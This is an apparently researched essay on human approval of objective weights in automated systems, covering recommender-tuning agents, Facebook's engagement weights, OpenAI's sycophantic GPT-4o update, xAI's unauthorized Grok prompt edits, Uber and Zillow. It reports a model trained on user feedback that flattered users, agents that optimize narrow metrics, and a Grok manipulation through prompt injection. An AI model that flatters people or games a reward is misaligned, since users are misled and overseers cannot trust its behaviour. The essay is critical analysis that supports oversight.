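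These changes affected what people saw without changing any objective weight, because a video can't appear unless a source nominates it, however heavily the scoring formula favors it. For new users with little history, the agent moved slots from sources that rely on past behavior to those that use the content and current context. Sessions in this group rose by 0.23%. The agent is prompted to judge each source by how efficiently it turns budget into engagement. A source that serves another purpose, such as local news, would therefore lose slots unless the operator protected it, and the change would not appear in the scoring formula.

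At Kuaishou, a person has to approve an idea before agents may write the code and run the test. A whitelist limits which parameters the agents can change, and each change first goes to a small group of users. In three weeks the agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 went live and 10 qualified for full rollout. Few of the 268 rejected ideas failed on their merits. Conflicts, such as another experiment having already reserved the parameter, accounted for 64.7% of rejections, and missing data for 14.5%. Weak reasoning or a risk to a guardrail accounted for just 1.2%, or about three ideas.

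Another Kuaishou team gives people a narrower role in *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent for shopping recommendations. Human reviewers may stop a strategy that endangers the system, but may not edit it or judge its benefits. The agent runs live rounds on 10% of traffic, and between rounds it reads the results and picks the next parameters. It compares strategies using a weighted sum of gains in the core metrics, minus a penalty for losses in guardrail metrics. The paper doesn't identify who chose those weights.

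The agent went through five strategies in eight days. The last one raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%), compared with 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%) for a strategy that human experts had tuned over 14 days. The intervals overlap too much to establish that the agent did better. The number of orders rose by 1.053% with the agent's strategy and by 2.250% with the experts', so the agent's gain seems to have come mostly from larger orders and the experts' mostly from more orders. A company might reasonably prefer either result. In this process the agent chooses between them, because that choice counts as a judgment about benefits.

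### Who approves full rollout?

Most of these companies keep a person involved in the last step. YouTube's engineers review the final metrics. At Pinterest, engineers select candidates for live tests and decide which ones ship, and Hou and colleagues argue that people should keep reviewing important launch decisions. At NetEase, engineers choose which candidates enter A/B tests, and people in the Launch Review then decide whether a tested candidate reaches everyone. Some companies also build approval into the software. Tencent's *RecSys Factory* (2026) saves human approvals with the state of each job so that a restart doesn't erase them.

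The final reviewer can catch drawbacks that the agent was never asked to consider. Meta's improved search model raised search volume by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, but showed results more slowly. The agents had optimized only for prediction accuracy, and Li and colleagues point out that such agents will not raise this kind of trade-off on their own. Meta detected the delay through a guardrail metric in the live test and accepted it in return for the extra searches.

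A guardrail's protection depends on what happens when a change crosses it. In offline tests, NetEase rejects any change that crosses one. Kuaishou's AgentX blocks only severe damage and refers moderate damage to a person, who can make an exception if the gains are large enough. It also combines several business goals into one weighted score, so a fall in one guardrail metric need not count against a change if other metrics rise. This reduces false alarms but introduces another set of objective weights. If someone lowers a protected metric's weight in that score, more changes that harm that metric will pass, even though no one has loosened a limit.

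CORAL has the weakest final approval step of the three main systems. A person monitors the agent's changes and their effects, but the changes take effect without that person's approval. Azhar and colleagues describe the process as having "no engineer in the loop" for individual decisions. They plan to gradually replace the remaining supervision with automatic checks on feasibility, safety and the size of each change. Small permitted changes can add up, as they can under LinkedIn's 1% rule. A source's budget that grew by 10% every three days would reach 2.6 times its original size within a month.

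NetEase started more cautiously but is moving in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues say their long-term goal is to automate live tests and rollout, so the company may later remove the human approval steps it now requires. Removing them would change who may set weights, which is arguably a bigger change than any single edit the agents have made so far.

### Why more experiments need stricter approval

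Suppose agents test 100 changes a week and none of them has any effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about five will still look significant by chance. A two-sided test splits these evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses, which leaves

100 × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 2.5 false improvements a week

or about 130 a year. The probability of at least one in any given week is 92%. A team that runs ten such tests a week would see one false improvement a month. These figures assume that the team reads each test once, at the end. If software checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good, the error rate is higher.

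Ten of the 100 live tests in AgentX qualified for rollout, far more than chance alone would produce. But if nine in ten changes do nothing, about two of those ten could have qualified by luck. The true number is probably lower, because Kuaishou also requires a minimum effect and checks the guardrails.

To keep the chance of one or more false positives among 100 tests below 5%, a team would have to require an effect about 1.8 times the margin of error of its 95% interval. YouTube's gains on the narrower metric meet this threshold, at 3.8 times for the new reward and 2.6 times for the tuning, but the two YouTube-wide gains fall short, at 1.7 and 1.4 times. This correction is unnecessary if YouTube measured the gains in fresh tests after choosing the winners, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. An engineer who reviews a winner should therefore ask how many other candidates the agents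 tried and whether anyone has repeated the test, though there may be little time for this at 100 experiments a week.

A lucky result does more damage when later work builds on it. NetEase's software compares each candidate with the current baseline, then rejects it (DISCARD), sets it aside for possible use (PACK), or writes it into the code from which all later experiments start (KEEP). Zhang and colleagues warn of a "KEEP ratchet", in which a lucky result becomes the next baseline.

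Suppose the baseline scores 0.7000 and the software keeps any candidate that scores at least 0.001 higher. A useless change scores 0.7012 by chance, so it becomes part of the code and the baseline rises to 0.7012. The next candidate is a real improvement worth 0.0015. It scores 0.7015, but the software rejects it because that is only 0.0003 above the new baseline. The recorded score can only go up, because the software never keeps a candidate that scores lower, so the chart looks like steady progress even if the true quality is flat or falling.

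NetEase's logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations, of which about 70 ended in KEEP. The software has an optional setting that measures how much scores vary between identical runs and raises the threshold to match. This setting was off in the configuration the team audited, so one good run was enough to change the baseline. The middle half of all candidates' results spanned about 0.0012, slightly more than the 0.001 the team used as a reference threshold in its analysis. That spread includes both noise and real differences between candidates, and nobody can tell how many of the 70 passed by luck without repeated runs.

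Zhang and colleagues recommend that the system "fail closed", meaning that without a measurement of the noise, it should keep nothing until repeat runs confirm the result. They have not yet tested this. For now the ratchet mainly wastes effort, because people still decide what goes live. In a system like YouTube's, where an agent also chooses the live tests, a similar error could reach users sooner.

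Meta's search team measured noise, but its threshold for accepting changes may be too low. In each round, the agents train about seven candidates and a *variance probe*, an extra run that shows how much the score varies by chance. A candidate has to beat the probe by 0.0005, a figure based on the average difference between past probe runs. If that means the average gap between two identical runs, and the noise follows a bell curve, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time. The agents accepted 29.6% of their candidates, or 325 out of 1,097. A probe that scores low by chance can also let all seven candidates in a round pass. Li and colleagues treat these acceptances only as decisions about where to search next, and acknowledge that some of the changes they kept made the score worse. The final model then had to pass a separate live test, which is better evidence than any of the 325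 acceptances.

Final human approval works best if the reviewer can see this history, but NetEase's records are incomplete. For one of its two feeds, the logs don't show the threshold used for any evaluation. They also lack a complete, permanent link between the offline candidates and the packages tested live. Nine Launch Reviews reported gains, such as a 2.06% rise in the share of users who consume content, but the available records omit the margins of error and the number of candidates the engineers had considered.

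## What went wrong at Facebook, OpenAI and xAI, and would sign-off have helped?

Companies' papers on automated tuning mostly describe changes that worked. Failures are easier to study through leaked documents or explanations that companies have to give in public. Leaked documents cover the weights that Facebook (now Meta) introduced in its News Feed in 2018. OpenAI published its own account of an April 2025 ChatGPT update, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one of a May 2025 change to its chatbot Grok.

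All three companies had a review procedure at the time. Facebook tested its weights before launch but kept one of the most criticized for almost three years despite staff warnings. OpenAI approved an update based on evidence that did not show the main problem. xAI says someone changed Grok's instructions without going through review.

| | Facebook, 2018 | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
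| Change | Points for reactions, comments and reshares | A new training reward based on user feedback, released with other changes | New text in Grok's instructions |
| Approver | Mark Zuckerberg announced the goal; who approved each number is unclear | Unnamed OpenAI staff | Nobody with authority, according to xAI |
| Evidence beforehand | Surveys, past experiments and three live tests; one employee's warning | Good offline and A/B results; unease among expert testers | None disclosed |
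| How people found the fault | User surveys, complaints from publishers and parties, internal research | Early usage and user feedback | Users noticed strange replies |
| Time to reversal | About 2 years and 9 months for the weight on anger | About 5 days | Hours |
| Later change in procedure | Repeated revisions of the formula, but no known new approval rule | Behavior problems can block a launch | Public instructions, extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring |

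### How Facebook set its points

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. In November the News Feed team chose a new main metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. MSI gave each interaction points based on its type and how well the people involved knew each other. The feed then favored posts likely to produce such interactions.

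Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced in January 2018 that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal's Hagey and Horwitz found from internal memos and training videos that the company also wanted to stop the fall in engagement.

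Staff had little more than a month to turn the goal into numbers. CNN's Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes the process from leaked documents. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 was:

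| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz put the RSVP at 30 points. A comment was significant if it contained about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a closeness factor, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A short insult from a stranger could therefore earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

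Facebook did more research on these weights than many weights get, but it studied a narrower question than the one it faced. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told CNN that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Comments of the same length earned the same points whether they were cruel or kind. The experiments measured how much people would post, which Facebook wanted to increase after a decline. Many surveyed users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text earned 30 points.

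Facebook also ran three live tests, with the scale at different strengths. A spokeswoman told CNN this was standard practice before any ranking change. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies how people use media for social change, thought a switch of this size needed far more testing.

Before the launch, at least one employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarized the Washington Post's reporting. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was already working against posts that bait people into reacting.

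Press coverage of this decision often focused on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook gave the same five points to all the new reactions, including "love". So Facebook did not set out to reward anger, but it still chose to value an angry face as highly as a heart.

### How long the warnings took to work

By the company's main measures, the new feed succeeded. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. The evidence of harm came from elsewhere:

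- In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in repeated surveys that their feeds had got worse.
- That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained by email that the feed was rewarding divisive posts. His staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".
- In November a Facebook researcher found that negative comments on links to BuzzFeed led to more clicks on those links, and that the pattern extended to 13 other popular publishers and domains.
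- In April 2019 two researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain described being stuck in negative campaigning.
- Later in 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

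The party had a reason to blame Facebook, and its self-reported estimate can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of a heated campaign. BuzzFeed also had a stake, since it depended on Facebook for traffic. But their complaints matched Facebook's own analysis of clicks and reactions, which didn't have this bias.

Facebook responded much faster to another problem. In April 2018 it found that its reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it was using a different balance, with more recommended video, in 11 countries. So the company could adjust the formula within about five months when its usage figures were at risk, whereas changing the weight on anger took more than two years.

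Reluctance to judge emotions accounts for some of that delay. In January 2020 Facebook decided to lower the weights on emoji reactions but keep them all equal. One researcher explained on a message board that others were wary of deciding how much different emotions were worth. They had some reason to be, since "haha" on a serious post is an insult in Myanmar, for instance, and a single number can't mean the same thing in every country. Equal weights also assign values to emotions, but the researcher's explanation suggests that staff saw them as neutral.

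The weight on anger fell first to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for about October 1, 2020, to zero. "Love" and "care" now counted 2, and "haha", "wow" and "sorry" counted 1. According to a July planning document, staff had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The decision to approve this weight was therefore based at least in part on publicity.

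Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the company set the weight on anger to zero. Users' activity on the site did not change, so Facebook did not have to choose between quality and engagement in this case. The company changed other weights in the same overhaul, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the accounts give no reason why it could not have tested a lower weight on anger in 2018.

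Meanwhile, Facebook's main safeguard against bad posts was weaker than it looked. If its software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. Nieman Lab quotes an employee's reaction: "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Someone who had approved a 50% penalty would have had little idea how rarely it mattered for the posts that spread furthest.

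### What Zuckerberg accepted and refused

The best evidence of Zuckerberg's role concerns reshares. The formula gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to attract as people passed it along, which staff called "downstream MSI". In tests, lowering this credit for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. In an April 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

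This condition used MSI to judge a correction to MSI. Suppose a misleading post passes through a long chain of reshares and provokes ten significant comments between strangers. These comments add 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points to the metric. If the correction stops the post from spreading, those 90 points are lost. The correction could pass only if people replaced the lost comments with others, or if the loss was too small to matter.

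The memo is one participant's account of a meeting, and she had argued for the change. The published accounts show that Zuckerberg personally decided at least some ranking changes, and that he wanted to protect engagement when he did. He had, however, allowed the correction for politics and health. The accounts do not establish that he picked the original point values or approved the zero for anger.

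Similar conditions applied lower in the company. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes an experiment in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts they would consider bad and ranked those lower in the feed. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. More of the bad content stayed, usage did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. Facebook faced a real trade-off here, unlike with the weight on anger.

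In August 2021, almost a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics.

Facebook disputed much of the coverage. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research had traced them to decades before Facebook existed. Others said that MSI was not a "sea change", since likes and comments had counted before, and that the company kept refining the formula. Joe Osborne, another spokesman, said that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the Times's sources had no authority to make decisions. Given these replies, how much harm the weights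 did is open to dispute, but the replies don't contradict Stepanov's record of the condition Zuckerberg set.

The leaks are also easy to misread because staff posted so freely on internal boards, as a former employee on Facebook's integrity team argued in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A worried comment from one researcher was not a company finding. But the same habit left an unusually full record. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists documents including launch announcements, planned changes to MSI for 2020, and an open discussion of whether comments made of stickers should count for less. In one document, an employee laments losing a tool that showed staff why a post ranked where it did. Facebook had plenty of written proposals and debate, so a rule that merely required documentation would have added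 little.

### An emergency change after the 2020 election

Facebook moved much faster in November 2020. Within days of the US presidential election, false claims of fraud were spreading widely, and staff proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score for the quality of a publisher's journalism. The score normally played a small part in the ranking. Three people with knowledge of the decision told Roose and colleagues that Zuckerberg agreed to raise its weight.

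As a result, CNN, NPR and the New York Times gained visibility, while highly partisan pages on the right and left lost it. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December Facebook confirmed it had reversed the change, as Deccan Herald reported.

Facebook controlled this change better than it had controlled the launch of MSI. Staff had spent months preparing "break glass" measures for a contested election, so Zuckerberg could choose from measures they had already prepared. One group proposed the change and someone else approved it. Facebook also restored the old weight within weeks.

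The decision to end the emergency change is harder to assess. Facebook called the measure temporary but did not say publicly how it would decide that the emergency was over, or what results might justify keeping the new weight. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said the company would study the experiments. Without stated criteria, an emergency change can last as long as someone wants, or end before anyone has evaluated what it achieved.

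### OpenAI's update and the wrong evidence

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI published two postmortems, a short one on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

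This was the release of a new model version, not a system retuning itself online. OpenAI trains a candidate, tests it and then replaces the old version with it. But the training does use objective weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores each practice answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and the model learns to give answers that score higher. The signals chosen and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

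The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could shift the balance:

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Score before | Score after adding 0.5 × feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Flatters the user | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

Training switches from favoring the correction to favoring the flattery once the weight on the added feedback signal passes 0.4, although nobody has changed the weight on the main signal. OpenAI believes that something similar happened, and that the changes in its update together weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

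User feedback may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, and the company's early assessment was that combining them caused the problem. Approving each change would therefore not have been the same as approving the combined model.

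OpenAI did test the full update before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But its A/B tests typically measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up is likely to earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. The A/B test could therefore show that training had worked, but it was poor evidence of whether the new reward was a good idea.

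Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand, had said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh favorable numbers against the testers' vague concern. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither postmortem names the person who decided.

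OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and saw by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A feed operator can reset a weight in a settings file, but OpenAI's training had already built the reward's effects into the model's parameters, so the company had to bring back the whole earlier model.

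Its new rules address the decision as well as the tests. Before the incident, the evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while those for problems such as hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI now committed to:

- approve the model's behavior explicitly at each launch, and treat deception, unreliability or a bad personality as possible reasons to stop it;
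- block a launch on the basis of testers' judgments, if necessary, even when A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The second commitment would have mattered most in April, because it lets a concern count before anyone can measure it. It doesn't specify how strong the concern must be or whose concern is enough. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter postmortem, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. That would be another change to the training objective, and someone would have to decide which behavior counts as satisfaction, a difficulty Kuaishou also faced with its search engine.

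### xAI's instructions and the missing review

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in replies to X users who had asked about other things. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with every conversation. Someone had added instructions for Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said had "circumvented" its existing review process.

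Instructions are sentences that a language model interprets, and unlike objective weights, they don't assign a number to any goal. But a company can edit either one quickly and change what millions of people see, so we can learn about one from a failure to control the other.

Users and journalists discovered the problem from Grok's replies, which continued for several hours that Wednesday, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025). The company did not name the employee, give the edit's exact wording or explain how it had got past review, so nobody outside xAI can check whether the change was unauthorized in the sense xAI meant.

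xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that no employee could edit them without review. And a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The first remedy had limited promise, because letting users see Grok's instructions had not prevented a similar incident in February 2025. An xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users found the line in Grok's instructions, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, took this as a sign that the system was working. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according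 to eWeek. So xAI had some kind of review in February, and it failed differently from the one in May.

A third failure followed in July, after the remedies. Late on July 7, an update to the surrounding code brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the update was live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8, so by those times the update stayed live for at least three more hours, despite the monitoring team that xAI had promised in May.

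xAI did not call this change unauthorized. The trouble was that an edit to one piece of code altered the text that Grok received. Publishing the instructions did not expose it either. The programmer Simon Willison checked the public history and could not find the line about political correctness. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it puts new instructions into use, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

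xAI kept the practice going. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly published instructions for several versions of Grok, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. In August 2026 Grok again posted false and violent statements about Musk, but this was a different kind of failure. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that users had manipulated it with text in their profiles, so it doesn't count as another unapproved change by staff.

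### Which failures could a signature have stopped?

A required signature would have been most useful at xAI in May, provided that software enforced it. xAI already had a rule requiring review of changes, but the employee still put the new text live. If the system had refused to load instructions without a recorded approval, the employee would also have needed to persuade a second person or bypass the check. Reviewers can still miss problems, as they did in February with a single line that users later recognized as a problem at once. In July, a reviewer would have needed to see the complete instructions after the update, because the edited code alone might have looked harmless. The same applies to weights when a change elsewhere alters a goal's effective weight but not its configured weight.

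Even an enforced sign-off blocks only changes that the approver opposes, so a review that ends with a company's owner will approve any change the owner wants. Musk publicly complained about some of Grok's political answers in 2025, and xAI then changed its instructions. By July 11, the changes had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions in a New York Times test, according to The Decoder.

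OpenAI had already approved its update, and a second executive looking at the same charts would probably have approved it too. A test for sycophancy or a required, separate sign-off from the expert testers might have changed the decision. The testers would sometimes be wrong that something feels "off" and would delay a good update, but that delay seems tolerable if a refusal only holds the release until someone has turned the concern into a test. In this case, a few days of testing for flattery would probably have been enough, since the problem was clear within two days of the full release.

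At Facebook, sign-off at launch could not have dealt with everything that followed. Publishers and political parties changed what they posted only after the new weights applied to everyone, so the launch tests could not show it. Someone needed to make a second decision some months later, using the complaints and user surveys. Facebook had much of this evidence by the end of 2018, but each fix had to win support separately while the original weights stayed in force. If the weights had been set to expire on a fixed date unless renewed, the people who wanted to keep them would have had to justify doing so.

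By April 2020, when Stepanov presented her proposal, Facebook had already tested the change on politics and health and liked the results enough to launch it there. Zuckerberg's condition was about engagement, so more data on misinformation would not have met it. A different outcome required either an approver who was responsible for the harm as well as for MSI, or a rule that a loss in MSI alone could not block a correction to MSI.

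An approver with other incentives would have made different mistakes. Raising the weight on news quality moved readers from Breitbart to CNN, and an official who cared only about misinformation might have ignored the risk of political bias or the cost to Facebook's business. Rosen argued that if Facebook penalized pages whose posts drew hateful comments, opponents could suppress a page by flooding it with such comments. These are good reasons to let the product team argue its case and to have someone else check whether a proposed penalty could be abused, but weaker reasons to give the final decision to the person whose success depends on the disputed metric. Still, any approver inside Facebook would have worked for Zuckerberg, who could have overruled a refusal.

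## Who decides how a pricing system trades profit against other aims?

Staff at Facebook argued for years over how many points an angry-face reaction should get, partly because nobody could say what a point was worth. Pricing systems make similar trade-offs in dollars. A shop or a ride-hailing app may want profit but also more customers, a larger market share or a reputation for fairness, and its software sets prices that balance these aims.

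### How a weight becomes a price

Suppose a shop pays 20 for an item and sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is

profit = (p − 20) × (100 − p)

which is highest at a price of 60. The shop then sells 40 units and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Now suppose the managers also want to grow, so they tell the software to treat each sale as worth an extra w. The software maximizes

(p − 20 + w) × (100 − p)

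and the best price becomes 60 − w/2.

| Extra value per sale (w) | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 58 | 42 | 1,596 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |

If someone later cuts the weight w from 20 to 0, the price rises by a fifth, from 50 to 60. Because nobody set the price directly, a rule that requires approval for price changes might not cover the edit.

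Small weights cost almost nothing. The lost profit is w²/4, so raising w from 0 to 4 costs 4, while raising it from 36 to 40 costs 76. A team that raises w by 4 at a time will learn little from the early steps about the cost of later ones.

For a company that buys things, the same weight has the opposite effect. If the company values each purchase at more than the resale profit, its software bids higher.

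### An outside cap on Uber's surge prices

Uber raises fares by a multiplier when too few drivers are available to meet demand. Like the constraint multipliers that some feeds use, the multiplier changes automatically, without anyone approving each value. After steep fares during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 brought accusations of price gouging, Uber reached an agreement with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, in July 2014 to limit its prices in emergencies, as Snyder (2014) reported in *Emergency in New York?* Uber planned a similar policy for the whole country.

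Schneiderman relied on a law passed in the 1970s, when heating oil prices were climbing. VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* says the law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" during "abnormal disruptions of the market". The agreement turned this vague standard into a numerical cap. Fox Business' *NY attorney general reaches deal with car service Uber* says that in an emergency, Uber had to stay within the range of its prices over the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest. VentureBeat says the three highest-priced *days* were excluded, which is stricter because one New Year's Eve can produce thousands of very high fares, so excluding only three fares would barely lower the cap.

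Suppose the highest multipliers on the five most expensive days were 6, 5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3. Counting by days, the cap is 3.5, the fourth-highest. Because the cap depends on Uber's own recent surge pricing, a month of higher everyday surges would raise the limit for the next emergency without anyone renegotiating it. Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reported a cap of 2.8 during winter storm Juno in January 2015. Uber's fares could reach nine times the normal rate on busy nights. For a later snowstorm, Digital Trends reported caps of 3.5 for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 for Uber Black.

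In that later storm, the cap applied until the mayor declared the snow emergency over. The Uber deal itself ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. Facebook, by contrast, gave no public criterion for ending its 2020 emergency ranking change.

The cap lowers fares but can leave riders without cars. With the demand formula above and only 30 available drivers, a price of 70 would match riders to cars. A cap of 50 leaves 50 people asking for 30 cars and gives other drivers less reason to go out in a storm. Schneiderman and Uber settled this trade-off once for a whole class of events. Uber could still change its surge formula below the cap without asking anyone.

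### Zillow's higher bids

Zillow, a property website, began buying, repairing and reselling homes in 2018. It wanted to earn fees on a large number of sales and roughly break even on the homes themselves. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that the company aimed to keep its return per home within 2% of zero while the business grew.

In the first quarter of 2021, the return before interest was 5.49%. An upper limit is unusual for a guardrail, but it made sense here because a high return suggested that Zillow was offering sellers too little. Zillow was also well behind its target for purchases.

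Most of what outsiders know about Zillow's response comes from a lawsuit. Investors led by Jeremy Jaeger drew on press reports and five unnamed former employees for their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). They allege that in the spring of 2021 Zillow started "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up with its rival Opendoor. They say analysts still priced each home with a spreadsheet and a model, but the system then added an amount to that price. One analyst said he could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one.

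A former data scientist estimated that one kind of add-on raised offers by about 4% on average at first, and by 7–8% after several increases between May and July. The analyst recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and seeing another $75,000 added. He said add-ons affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

Zillow's purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, but it sold only 3,032 that quarter (Michigan Public, 2021). In November it announced it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and predicted a further loss of $240–265 million (Zillow Group, 2021). Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

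The add-ons probably explain much of the loss but not all of it. Barton said the return per home would swing by about 12 percentage points, from a profit in the second quarter to a loss of 5–7% in the fourth, according to RealTrends (2021). Add-ons of 7–8%, a figure based on one person's recollection, would account for roughly 60% of that swing if nothing else had changed, but other things did. The investors also blame a backlog of repairs, which they say grew because Zillow cut what it paid contractors, and slow resales left the company more exposed to a cooling market.

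Zillow disputes what the add-ons were for. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes them as manual adjustments to make the pricing algorithms more accurate. If Zillow added 4% because it expected a home to sell for 4% more, it was correcting a forecast, but if it did so to win more sellers, it was putting a weight on volume. The offer price would be the same either way. Even the analyst whose figures the system overrode believed the add-on was a forecast of the home's value 60 to 90 days later, though he couldn't give a specific basis for this.

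The evidence for a weight on volume is fairly strong. The data scientist recalled managers announcing "aggressively" higher offers and a greater appetite for risk, at meetings where missed purchase targets were a regular topic. But they also discussed whether the model was underestimating how fast prices were rising, and it probably was. A company can raise its offers for both reasons at once. Recording the expected resale price and the premium for volume as separate numbers would let one person approve the premium and another check the forecast against actual sales.

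It is not clear that requiring more approvals would have helped. According to the investors, staff discussed the add-ons openly in monthly planning meetings, and executives supported the new strategy. Analysts complained that the add-ons were too high, but the machine-learning team insisted they were correct. The data scientist thought the project unofficially ended around August, when Zillow could see it would reach its target, but he didn't believe anyone removed the add-ons. The analyst said they continued until November. If both are right, Zillow kept paying for extra volume after it had enough, which an expiry date or a limit on unsold homes could have prevented.

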